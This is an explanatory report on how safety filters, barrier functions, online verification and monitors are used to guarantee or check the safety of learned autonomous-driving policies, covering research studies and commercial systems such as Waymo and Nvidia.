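Simplex monitors can be abrupt, because the car may go from cruising to full braking in a single step. *Control barrier functions* allow smaller corrections. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state, and the safe set consists of the states where h is zero or more. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, use this condition for systems that move in steps:

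h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −γ × h(current state), with γ above 0 and at most 1

In other words, h may lose at most a fraction γ of its value in one step. A positive number that only ever loses a fraction of itself never becomes negative, so the car never leaves the safe set. At each step, the filter takes in the state and the network's action, and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_network‖² over all actions u that the car can perform and that satisfy the condition

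If the network's own action satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest action that does.

For the braking car, the Hamilton–Jacobi value (the gap minus the stopping distance) can serve as h. At 10 metres per second with a gap of 14 metres, h is 4. Suppose the network outputs an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, which would reduce h to about 2.8 a tenth of a second later. With γ = 0.5, h may fall to 2, so the filter allows the acceleration. With γ = 0.1, h may fall only to 3.6, so the filter brakes at about 3 metres per second squared. A small γ therefore makes the filter intervene earlier, well before full braking is necessary.

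The guarantee depends on choosing an h for which the problem always has a solution. If h is the gap alone and γ = 0.5, the network can hold 10 metres per second until the gap is down to 2 metres, although the car needs 10 metres to stop. Soon afterwards, even full braking cannot satisfy the condition, so the filter's problem has no solution.

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, note that no general method finds a valid h for vehicles with limited brakes and steering, so engineers often use one that isn't guaranteed to be valid. They instead calculate what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route and use the smallest clearance during that manoeuvre as h, so that braking always satisfies the condition.

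The filters were tested on ten learned policies whose training had deliberately been stopped early, so that they drove fast and crashed often. The simulations had 16 vehicles on a roundabout or 12 at an intersection. Each filter had 60 one-minute runs.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee lapsed | Vehicles switched to the fallback, per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
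| None | 1.39 | 60 | – |
| Best barrier that looks one step ahead | 0.25 | 60 | – |
| Barrier with a fixed look-ahead | 0 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Braking fallback whenever a check fails | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| Barrier based on braking to a standstill | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

Every collision under the one-step filters followed a step at which the optimisation problem had no solution. Filters with a long enough lookahead prevented all collisions, and the new barrier switched vehicles to the fallback a twentieth as often as the filter that can only accept or brake.

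The proof assumes that every vehicle is automated, runs the filter and shares its position and route without delay, and that there are no pedestrians or cyclists. Xu and colleagues also replaced all 1,264 human drivers in recordings of a real roundabout with cars running the filter. There were no collisions, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. But the filter's specification did not include right of way. Its cars would typically pull out in front of a vehicle 1.4 seconds away, while human drivers wanted a gap of 3.9 seconds. The other vehicle sometimes had to brake.

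Choosing the closest safe action can also leave a car stuck. Suppose a network steers straight towards a destination on the far side of a parked lorry. At each step, the smallest correction that prevents a collision is to slow down. The car eventually stops behind the lorry, where the network still commands acceleration and the filter still overrides it. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes how filters create such resting points, as well as endless loops, in systems that would otherwise have reached their goal. Tuning the controller and the filter together can remove some of them, but the paper's method covers only linear systems with linear controllers, which excludes neural networks.

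### Planning an escape at every step

A *predictive safety filter* checks each action the network proposes, without needing a formula for the whole safe set. It predicts where the action would lead from the current state, then searches for a sequence of further actions that avoids collisions and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill off the road. If it finds one, the car takes the network's action and the filter stores the sequence. Otherwise, the car takes the next action in the sequence stored earlier. The car always has a safe sequence to follow, provided it starts with one and the model used for prediction is right.

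The search can miss an escape that exists, and then the filter overrules the network for nothing. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, put a limit on this error. Their filter draws N random sequences and intervenes only if all of them are unsafe. They require

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

If the filter intervenes, then with confidence 1 − β, a randomly drawn sequence had at most an ε chance of being safe. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the number of sequences drawn, N, is 757. If more than a tenth of the possible sequences were safe, the probability that none of the 757 drawn was safe would be less than 0.9⁷⁵⁷, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

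This limits how many safe escapes the filter may have overlooked when it intervenes, not how often it intervenes. The limit also depends on how the filter draws its sequences. If it rarely tries swerving left, a safe escape to the left hardly counts. In one test, a robot got stuck among obstacles when the filter drew its sequences from a single cluster, but reached the goal when the filter explored several clusters.

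Park and colleagues also tested the filter at a simulated intersection without traffic lights, where a learned controller set the speed of every vehicle. With five vehicles, the controller alone had collisions in 15 of 100 cases. The filter prevented all of them, but it intervened in 38 cases, at least 23 of which would have ended without a collision anyway. With three vehicles, it intervened in 8 cases and prevented 4 collisions. The proportion of unnecessary interventions was therefore higher with more vehicles, even though the theoretical limit was the same.

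### Checking against everything other drivers may do

Predictive filters need a forecast of what other road users will do, and the most likely forecast is often wrong. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* instead calculates every position that each road user could legally reach in the next few seconds. This reachability analysis covers only the current scene, so it doesn't require analyzing all possible traffic in advance.

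Any planner, learned or not, may propose a trajectory. The verifier finds the latest point on it from which the car could still escape, and plans a *fail-safe trajectory* from there that brakes or swerves. This trajectory must avoid every position that other road users could reach, and end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as one with enough distance to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. In related work, Pek and Althoff showed that the time needed to compute such states grows only linearly with the number of road users.

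The car may drive only trajectories that come with a fail-safe ending. It starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each later cycle, either the verifier approves a new trajectory or the car continues with the old one, including its fail-safe ending. The old ending remains valid because it already allowed for everything that other drivers could legally do. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey traffic rules.

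Pek and Althoff conducted 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. For one, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, and they placed a foam car in the BMW's lane. The planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 metres per second without reacting to the foam car, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it just in front of the obstacle. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The calculations took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three experiments they describe in detail, and the car stayed safe in all 127.

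Pek and Althoff recorded four human-driven trips of 17 kilometres near Munich and ran the checks afterwards to see how often the verifier would intervene in dense traffic. On the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed. They examined each failure and judged about half of the interventions justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. Most of the others occurred because the verifier had no right-of-way rules, so it guarded against oncoming cars that should have waited. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent.

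The same kind of check works for very different planners. *SanDRA* (2025) uses it to test a language model's suggested manoeuvres one at a time until one passes, and computes fail-safe manoeuvres in parallel.

### Where the safe alternative fails

Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into view. As with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the guarantee doesn't cover a lorry that the sensors have missed, and a filter that shares the network's perception will miss it too. Separate sensors help only if they fail nearly independently. If an end-to-end policy outputs only a trajectory, the filter needs its own way to detect pedestrians and vehicles, usually a second neural network that nobody can fully verify.

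The car may also have no safe place to stop. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it takes about 3.5 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. From 30 metres per second on a motorway, it needs 7.5 seconds and 112 metres, and is then stationary in a lane where others are driving at full speed. It could pull over, unless roadworks or a broken-down vehicle block the shoulder. A car can also stay safe without stopping by following traffic at a sufficient distance, but it cannot rely on this if a sensor has failed. Pek and Althoff's driving experiments went no faster than 15 metres per second, so they provide little evidence about motorways.

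Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, respond by simulating a library of fallback manoeuvres in parallel and choosing the one that leaves the network the most freedom. Their tests included simulated highway driving with sudden losses of grip. A library also reduces the error that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) calls "safety evaluation on backup", in which the filter judges the network's action only by what the fallback could do next. If the only fallback is braking, the filter will override a network that was about to steer safely around an obstacle. But a library helps only if it contains a manoeuvre that suits the situation, and Kim and colleagues' guarantee covers only a limited time ahead.

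Hard braking can also cause a rear-end crash. Pek and Althoff leave following vehicles in the same lane out of their calculations, because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. Suppose the filter makes a car brake fully from 30 metres per second, and a driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The driver needs a gap of 45 metres but has only 30, so the cars collide. The follower is legally at fault and the theorem still holds, but it does not protect the passengers from a crash caused by unnecessary braking.

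Gentler fallbacks reduce this danger but lead to more interventions. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the trade-off for a car that also allows for hidden road users. From 20 metres per second, stopping takes 2.5 seconds when braking at 8 metres per second squared and 5 seconds when braking at 4. Other road users could reach many more places in the longer time, so more of the network's plans fail the check. The paper uses 4 metres per second squared as a compromise.

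### Adjusting caution to the network's confidence

Engineers usually set a filter's level of caution once, for instance by fixing γ, but Borquez and Fisac tried changing it during the drive. They used a simulator for F1TENTH, a racing competition with cars a tenth of normal size. Their end-to-end policy turned laser scans into steering and speed. It had trained on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners, and they tested it on three with sharp corners in both directions.

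The filter evaluated three escapes: braking while steering straight, fully left, or fully right. Its barrier h was the clearance to the edge of the track along the best of the three. To measure confidence, Borquez and Fisac trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the scans that the policy usually receives. A poor reconstruction means the scene is unfamiliar. The system then set γ between 0.08 for an unfamiliar scene and 0.55 for a familiar one.

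They ran 60 laps with the tyre grip that the filter assumed, and 60 with much less grip, without adjusting the filter's model.

| Filter | Crashes, expected grip | Average lap | Crashes, low grip | Average lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s (15 laps) | 60 | – |
| Always cautious (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted to confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

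With the expected grip, every filter prevented all crashes, as the proof implies, and their caution added only about a second per lap. With low grip, the proof no longer applied, but the filters still prevented most crashes, and the adjustable filter was safe and the fastest.

The success with low grip was partly luck, because the confidence measure can't detect grip. Confidence fell at sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and those happened to be the corners where low grip was dangerous. On an icy bend that the policy had driven many times, confidence would stay high and the filter would stay permissive. Borquez and Fisac state this condition and call the results preliminary. The method is a sensible way to use the filter's excess caution, but it doesn't extend the proof.

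### When the filter hides a weak driver

A good safety filter can give a car an excellent crash record even when its learned driver is poor. Tsai and Hariri tested this in a highway simulator by giving the car faulty commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up its fuel, none of which necessarily causes a collision. The car completed 44 per cent of its missions both without a filter and with a Simplex safety layer. The Simplex layer met its specification, which did not require the car to complete its missions. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the completion rate to 73 per cent.

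Filters can also make training less effective. In the braking example, a filter with γ = 0.1 brakes at about 3 metres per second squared whether the network outputs an acceleration of 1 or 5. Because the outcome is the same, training doesn't steer the network toward the lower value. A network trained this way may come to depend on the filter and keep proposing dangerous actions.

Xu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to how much the filter changes each action. They trained their crash-prone policies further with the filter in place, which prevented collisions during this training. When they removed the filter, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre instead of 0.89. When switched back on, the filter changed 6.1 per cent of actions instead of 13.7. Counting interventions as well as crashes would let engineers spot a weak driver before the filter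 meets a situation it can't handle.

### Training the certificate with the network

Engineers can also try to prove that the network itself drives safely, so that it needs no supervisor. In a *neural barrier certificate*, h is a second neural network trained alongside the driving policy. Training penalises three kinds of mistake: a negative h at a permitted starting state, an h of zero or more at a collision, and an action by the policy that reduces h too quickly. If none of these mistakes occurs in any state, the policy avoids collisions whenever it starts from a permitted state.

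Training checks only a sample of states, so a perfect training score doesn't rule out mistakes in the rest. A separate verifier, of the kind described earlier, has to search the whole set of states. In *training on counterexamples*, engineers add any state where the verifier finds a mistake to the training data, then train again and repeat the check.

Suppose the policy brakes at 5 metres per second squared and has a top speed of 15 metres per second, and the first certificate treats a one-second gap as safe. The verifier might find a counterexample in which a car travelling at 12 metres per second has a gap of 12 metres but needs 14.4 metres to stop. After more training, the certificate might require a three-second gap. This certificate passes because braking always preserves a three-second gap at these speeds. But it requires 45 metres at top speed, where 22.5 would be enough. The loop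 can therefore end in a valid but very conservative certificate, and it may not end at all.

Verified certificates exist only for small systems, like the control tasks in the 2026 verification competition. Xu and colleagues mention learned barriers that guide more than a thousand agents, but nobody has verified those.

A *differentiable safety layer* puts the barrier optimisation inside the network, as its last step. Training can then calculate how the network's weights affect the corrected action, and adapt the rest of the network to the layer. The proof covers only this last step. If h is valid and the layer receives the correct state, the output satisfies the barrier condition whatever the earlier layers produce. Proving this is much easier than verifying the whole network, but it has the same requirements as an external filter.

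In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) add a branch to an existing driving policy that corrects it only in states where the policy would eventually crash but a correction could bring the car back to where the policy is safe. They prove that, with exact knowledge of these states, the correction never affects safe driving and always achieves a recovery. These guarantees may not hold for the trained system, because neural networks estimate which states qualify and no verifier checks the estimates.

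The test used 1,708 simulated scenarios from real driving logs. The original policy collided or left the road in 244 of them, and the correction repaired 117 of those. It also made 13 of the 1,464 safe scenarios unsafe, which the theorem would have ruled out if the estimates had been exact. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data repaired 111 scenarios but made 593 safe ones unsafe. Confining the changes to a few states therefore prevented most of this harm, even without a guarantee. In one repaired scenario, the corrected policy sped up to get clear of a car coming from the side, which a fallback that can only brake could not do.

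### What the combination inherits

In a supervised car, the network provides the everyday driving skill, including the ability to make progress in traffic that no one has modelled. The checked component provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on the network's weights, so a company can retrain the network every week without redoing the proof. Crash statistics for the old version, by contrast, are weak evidence of how safe the new one is. Engineers must also verify a neural certificate again after every update, because it covers only one set of weights.

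The car also inherits the proof's dependence on its assumptions. If the filter prevents every crash while they hold, then

P(crash) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails)

Engineers need far fewer miles to measure the right-hand side than to measure a fatal crash rate, because missed objects and unexpectedly slippery roads are much more common than deaths. That also makes the limit loose. Suppose an assumption fails once in 10,000 miles, and one in 10,000 of those failures leads to a fatal crash. The car's fatal crash rate is then one per 100 million miles, roughly the human level, but the proof only limits it to one per 10,000 miles. The remaining factor of 10,000 depends on how often the car avoids a fatal crash after an assumption fails, and the evidence for that is still statistical.

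## What did one highway study find when it verified and shielded the same network?

Prebet and colleagues tested one small driving network in simulation, tried to verify it, and then ran it behind safety filters. The verification and the filters both came from the same proof, so the study shows what each method adds on the same task.

The task came from ABZ 2025, a formal methods conference that set entrants a shared highway-driving problem. The organisers supplied a written specification, the highway-env simulator, and four networks trained in it by reinforcement learning, two to drive well and two to crash.

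### A proof about two cars

KeYmaera X works in *differential dynamic logic*, a language that describes a controller and the physics around it as one program. Some steps in such a program are ordinary computing, and others let time pass while positions and speeds follow the equations of motion. A safety theorem has the form

safe start → [(control; motion)*] no collision

The star means the loop may run any number of times, and the square brackets mean that after every possible run, the cars have not collided, whatever the other driver does within the model's limits.

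The program also leaves the ego car's exact behaviour open. Prebet and colleagues proved safety for a *control envelope*, a rule that permits any acceleration that passes a test and requires braking otherwise. The proof covers any controller that stays inside the envelope, including a neural network.

The test compares where the two cars would stop. Suppose the ego car has speed v and guaranteed braking b, and picks an acceleration a that it may keep for T seconds. In that time it covers d = vT + ½aT² and reaches speed v + aT. Adding the braking distance from that speed gives a total of

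v²/2b + (1 + a/b)d

The car ahead, at speed v_o and braking as hard as the model allows (b_o), stops after v_o²/2b_o. The acceleration passes if the gap plus this distance is larger than the ego car's total. (A slightly different test applies if the ego car would stop within the T seconds.)

For example, if both cars travel at 20 metres per second and brake at 5 metres per second squared, their stopping distances cancel out. If T is 1 second, the ego car may brake fully at any gap, hold its speed if the gap is over 20 metres, and accelerate at 5 metres per second squared if the gap is over 45 metres. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses a similar distance but always assumes full acceleration during the response time, while this test uses the acceleration the controller picked.

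The proof follows the same pattern as the one for the cartoon car. It relies on a condition that stays true from one observation to the next: the ego car could keep its current acceleration until the next observation is due, then brake, and still stop behind the other car. With written guidance from the researchers, KeYmaera X completed the main proof in about 15 seconds.

A second theorem covers an ego car with the other car behind it, where the fallback is to accelerate. Neither theorem covers a car with one vehicle close ahead and another close behind, which could need both fallbacks at once.

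### From the proof to the network

The study's network scores braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest score. The *ModelPlex* method converts the envelope into a formula that a computer can check for any state and action. Braking always satisfies this formula, and the other two actions satisfy it when they pass the stopping test.

Prebet and colleagues used the formula in two safety filters. Their monitor, based on VeriPhy, replaces any forbidden action with braking. Their shield uses Justified Speculative Control, which takes the highest-scoring action that the formula permits.

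The formula can also be used to verify the network before it drives. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) introduced a method for this, called *VerSAILLE*, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They proved that if the network picks a permitted action in every state from which the envelope is safe, the theorem applies to the network itself. The result covers drives of any length, even though the verifier only has to check individual decisions.

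Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they can't check the highway formula, which contains squared speeds. Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool, now called *NCubeV*, that replaces each curve with straight-line pieces and runs an ordinary verifier on the result. It then checks each suspected failure against the exact formula. This check is manageable because a ReLU network is linear within each region where the verifier finds a suspected failure, so the check involves only the network's few inputs.

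Teuber and colleagues first applied the tool to networks that produce advice for pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. With the other aircraft in level flight, the tool proved two of eight networks safe and found failures in the other six. One network output an instruction to descend for a climbing aircraft, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. The largest network they had verified by then had 270 neurons.

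### A clean test record with 14,917 unsafe regions

The first highway network had two layers of 256 neurons. Prebet and colleagues reported in a talk on the study that it drove 1,000 runs in the simulator's ordinary traffic without a crash. A 3.6-hour NCubeV analysis, limited to the ego car and one car ahead, then found 14,917 regions of states in which the network picks a forbidden action.

The verifier counts a failure separately for each linear piece of the network, so the number of regions doesn't measure how much of the road is dangerous. A forbidden action also doesn't always end in a crash, since the car ahead may not brake. The researchers took sample states from the regions and started the simulator there. These runs produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard.

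The study also included 1,000 simulations with a hard-braking car ahead, each starting from a state where a crash was avoidable. The network crashed in 996 of them. The table compares the average reward, a score that favours speed and penalises crashes, with and without the filters.

| Traffic | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
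| Car ahead brakes hard | 5.44, 996 crashes | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

In ordinary traffic, the monitor reduced the car's reward somewhat, but the shield did not. When accelerating would be unsafe, the shield can let the car hold its speed, whereas the monitor always brakes. When the vehicle ahead braked hard, both filters tripled the reward, because the car stops earning reward once it crashes.

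The filtered runs don't quite meet the conditions of the theorem. The original version of Justified Speculative Control also includes the motion check from Fulton and Platzer. If the observed motion doesn't fit the model, the shield allows any action, because the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe. The simulator's physics differed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues relaxed it to test only whether the envelope is safe from the current state. They also had to widen the envelope's speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The absence of crashes is therefore partly an experimental result, and 1,000 runs without a crash establish with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such runs end in one.

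### Training a better network

For their second attempt, Prebet and colleagues added more dangerous situations to the training. At each decision, other cars had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80 per cent of runs began in states where a crash was avoidable. They also cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make it easier to verify, and assumed that the ego car always had full braking power.

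This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car, and its reward of 16.08 was close to the first network's reward with a filter. But verification took 1.9 hours and found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations that started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a hard-braking car.

The second network wasn't necessarily worse than the first, since its verification covered up to four cars ahead instead of one. The verifier also finds failures however rare they are, while the 1,000 test runs started from random simulator-generated states, which may hardly ever include the ones where the network fails. The study doesn't estimate how often those states would arise in traffic, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it. It does show that the network lacks the kind of safety guarantee the theorem would provide, which the test runs alone gave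 little reason to suspect.

Neither attempt produced a network that passed verification. Teuber and colleagues had already said that the main obstacle to further case studies was the shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time. In the highway study, only the filtered driving policies came close to having a guarantee.

### When "brake" means "accelerate"

Prebet and colleagues traced many of the failures to differences between the written specification and the simulator. The most surprising difference involved the networks that the organisers supplied. According to the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator, the command lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a simple controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" changed the target to 15 and the car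 sped up. A proof that relies on braking does not apply to such a car, so the researchers changed the setting and trained their own networks.

The simulator's traffic was also too gentle. Its cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, developed to study congestion, and rarely brake hard. In simulation, the ego car always had full braking power, although the specification guarantees only a lower minimum. Training therefore did little to teach the first network to leave room for an emergency stop. The simulated runs also seemed to start from only a small part of the permitted states, which helps to explain how a network with thousands of unsafe regions could pass 1,000 tests.

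Some crashes came from the simulator's use of the Euler method, which approximates continuous motion in short steps. When the researchers replayed the second network's crashes with the ego car braking throughout, the car still crashed in 181 of the ordinary-traffic cases and 40 of the hard-braking ones, which the theorem rules out. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second needs exactly 40 metres to stop. If a simulator updates ten times a second and moves the car at the speed it had at the start of each step, the car takes 41 metres. With 100 updates a second, it takes 40.1. Finer steps eliminated these false crashes, but nearly all the crashes that the network caused remained.

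Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, in its present form, is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks. They acknowledge that when a model and a simulator disagree, the error may be in the model. In this study, they could use the organisers' document to determine which was wrong, but many projects have no such document.

### Other entries to the same challenge

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues put a filter around the supplied networks that makes the car brake when the gap falls below the distance that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires. Without the filter, the networks crashed in 210 of 400 runs, nearly all of them with the networks trained to crash. With various versions of the filter, they crashed once in 800 runs. That crash, on a three-lane road, happened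 because the simulator reports only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and the one in the car's own lane was not among them until too late.

One version of the filter required a gap large enough to stop from top speed behind a stationary vehicle. This was so cautious that, on a single lane, the car using the network trained to drive well dropped back until it could no longer detect a vehicle ahead, then slowed to a halt. It covered an average of about 80 metres in 100 seconds. With another version, which also required the car to accelerate when the gap was ample, the car covered 1.44 kilometres, but the filter had to override 40 per cent of the network's decisions when the network made one decision per second.

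Bombarda and colleagues used a program to prove that their filter follows its rules, for example that it outputs "slower" whenever the gap is too short. This is much weaker than proving that the car won't collide, because the proof doesn't include the car's motion. It would hold even if "slower" made the car speed up, which can happen with the supplied networks.

In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) check the network's preferred actions one at a time. Their shield looks ahead only to the next decision and takes the first action that keeps the time to collision at 2 seconds or more. They report that it prevented collisions on one-lane and three-lane roads with little loss of efficiency. But two cars at the same speed have an infinite time to collision however close they are, so the protection against sudden braking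 depends on what the shield's model allows the car ahead to do. In *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) use simulated runs to estimate how well a driving agent handles disturbances, which gives statistical evidence instead of a proof.

### One lane and exact positions

Prebet and colleagues consider two cars in a lane the central problem even for wider roads, but the number of cases grows quickly with extra lanes. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computed shields for the same simulator that keep cars 20 metres apart. The shield's size was 358 with two lanes and a fixed speed, and 232,216 with three lanes and a variable speed, though the larger shield still took only 50 seconds to compute. A fixed distance is also a simpler requirement than the stopping test, which depends on both cars' speeds.

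The simulator gave the highway networks positions and speeds as numbers, so they never had to recognise a car. The theorem, the monitor and the shield all rely on these numbers being exact. To use the same proof with a camera, engineers would need a perception contract and a matching margin in the stopping test.

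## What do driving systems on the road combine, and what do their makers claim?

Unlike the networks in the highway study, commercial driving systems have to detect other cars with their own sensors, and their networks are far too large to verify. Most companies therefore add some kind of check on the learned policy, but they publish much less about the check than about the policy.

### Waymo's learned check on a learned driver

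In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo rejects pure end-to-end control, in which one model takes in pixels and outputs steering commands, because it is hard to see how such a model makes its decisions. It also rejects the older modular design, with separate networks for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, as unmaintainable at scale. Waymo now uses a few large models that learn from data what matters in a scene.

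A separate layer in the car checks every trajectory before the car follows it. According to Waymo, this layer compares each trajectory with physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer sounds like the safety filters described earlier, except that Waymo calls it "AI-based". It uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

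What engineers can prove about this layer depends on which part is learned. If networks only supply positions and speeds and a written formula makes the decision, engineers can prove that the formula rejects every dangerous plan as long as its inputs are correct. If a network makes the decision, they would have to verify that network, which is the problem a filter is supposed to avoid. Waymo's description fits either design and includes no claim of a mathematical proof.

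A good reason to use learning in the checker is that written rules can miss exceptions. "Never enter a junction on a red light" is an easy rule to write, but a police officer may wave cars through a red light after a crash. A checker that applied only the written rule would block the correct manoeuvre.

A learned checker can also prevent many crashes without a proof of safety. Suppose the driver proposes a dangerous plan once in 100,000 miles and the checker misses one in 1,000 of these. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the driver's, a dangerous plan gets through once in 100 million miles. But if 1 per cent of the dangerous plans come from scenes that both systems misread, one gets through about every 9 million miles. Waymo's description includes no figures for missed plans or for how often the layer intervenes. Outsiders can't test the layer separately, so they have to judge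 it by the whole car's crash record.

Waymo uses another learned system, the Waymo Critic, to look for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars drive each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo says that without the Critic, its driving system would risk "grading its own homework". That risk remains wherever the two systems share blind spots.

Waymo also says its mileage makes clear that cameras alone are not enough. The mileage can't show this, because all of it comes from cars that also used radar and laser scanners, with no camera-only cars for comparison. It is strong evidence for Waymo's own combination.

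### Nvidia's arbiter

Nvidia supplies chips and driving software to carmakers such as Mercedes-Benz. Its Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model that writes out its reasoning as it plans. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a full system that combines Alpamayo with a classical driving stack and uses a "policy and safety evaluator" to choose between their trajectories.

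A car with an arbiter can crash in two ways. The arbiter may accept a dangerous plan from the learned model, or it may switch to the classical stack when that stack's plan is dangerous. A guarantee would have to rule out both. A classical stack is easier to inspect than a neural network, but that doesn't prove it safe. And if both stacks work from the same list of detected objects, neither will account for a lorry missing from that list.

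Outsiders can test part of Nvidia's system because the company released Alpamayo 1, a model with 10 billion parameters, along with a simulator and more than 1,700 hours of driving data. Researchers can give the model altered scenes like those that made systems fail in Fail2Drive. However, Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes Alpamayo as a teacher for the networks in production cars, which don't run Alpamayo itself. The faults of a production network may therefore differ from those of its teacher. Nvidia also did not release the arbiter, which matters most for a safety argument.

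NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" and development processes certified by TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company. Such certification shows that engineers worked in an orderly way, but it doesn't establish a limit on how often the arbiter is wrong.

### Mobileye, Tesla and Wayve

Mobileye's researchers published the rules for its safety check as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, so anyone can prove theorems about the formulas or find mistakes in them, as Koopman and colleagues did. The researchers also argue that independent parts seldom fail together, and Mobileye accordingly builds separate perception systems, one using cameras and another using radar and laser scanners. The guarantee depends on how often both systems miss the same object, which outsiders can't easily measure.

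Tesla and Wayve, a London company, rely much more on the learned driving model. Wayve trains a single model end to end and aims to use it in many cities and makes of car. The model is proprietary, so researchers can't test it as they test open systems, or examine any checks around it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses only cameras and requires an attentive human driver. Much of what the public knows about its internal checks comes from federal investigations.

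There are serious arguments for relying on learning. A written limit blocks some sensible manoeuvres, and an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a crash. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper on end-to-end systems to a UN working group. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan said these systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less because they depend less on detailed maps. Japan also warned that investigators can see little of how such a system decides, may not be able to reproduce its behaviour and have trouble finding the cause of an accident. It wants the group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

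Tesla tells customers and investors that FSD is far safer than a human driver. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading. Outsiders can't check the claim because they still lack the mileage and crash data described earlier.

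### Into the construction zone

Waymo's June 2026 recall shows that a system with an excellent crash record can repeat a dangerous mistake. Waymo gives its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled all 3,871 driving systems that could use freeways without a human driver.

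One passenger said the car sped up with construction lights flashing and police in the distance, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

In its report to NHTSA, Waymo said the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These two faults call for different guarantees.

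If a car recognised the zone and entered it anyway, a written specification could have helped. Engineers could have ranked "stay out of closed lanes" above most other rules and checked, by proof or exhaustive search, whether any plan that enters a closed lane could still rank highest. They would have to allow some exceptions, such as entering an empty closed lane to avoid hitting a stationary lorry. A filter that only prevents collisions would not have been enough, because it would let the car enter a closed lane that was empty.

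If the car didn't recognise a construction zone, a rule about closed lanes would not have applied. Waymo would have needed tests with enough varied construction zones to catch this fault before release. The validation layer should have been another chance to stop the cars, but if it was running that spring, it failed to block at least 13 of these plans.

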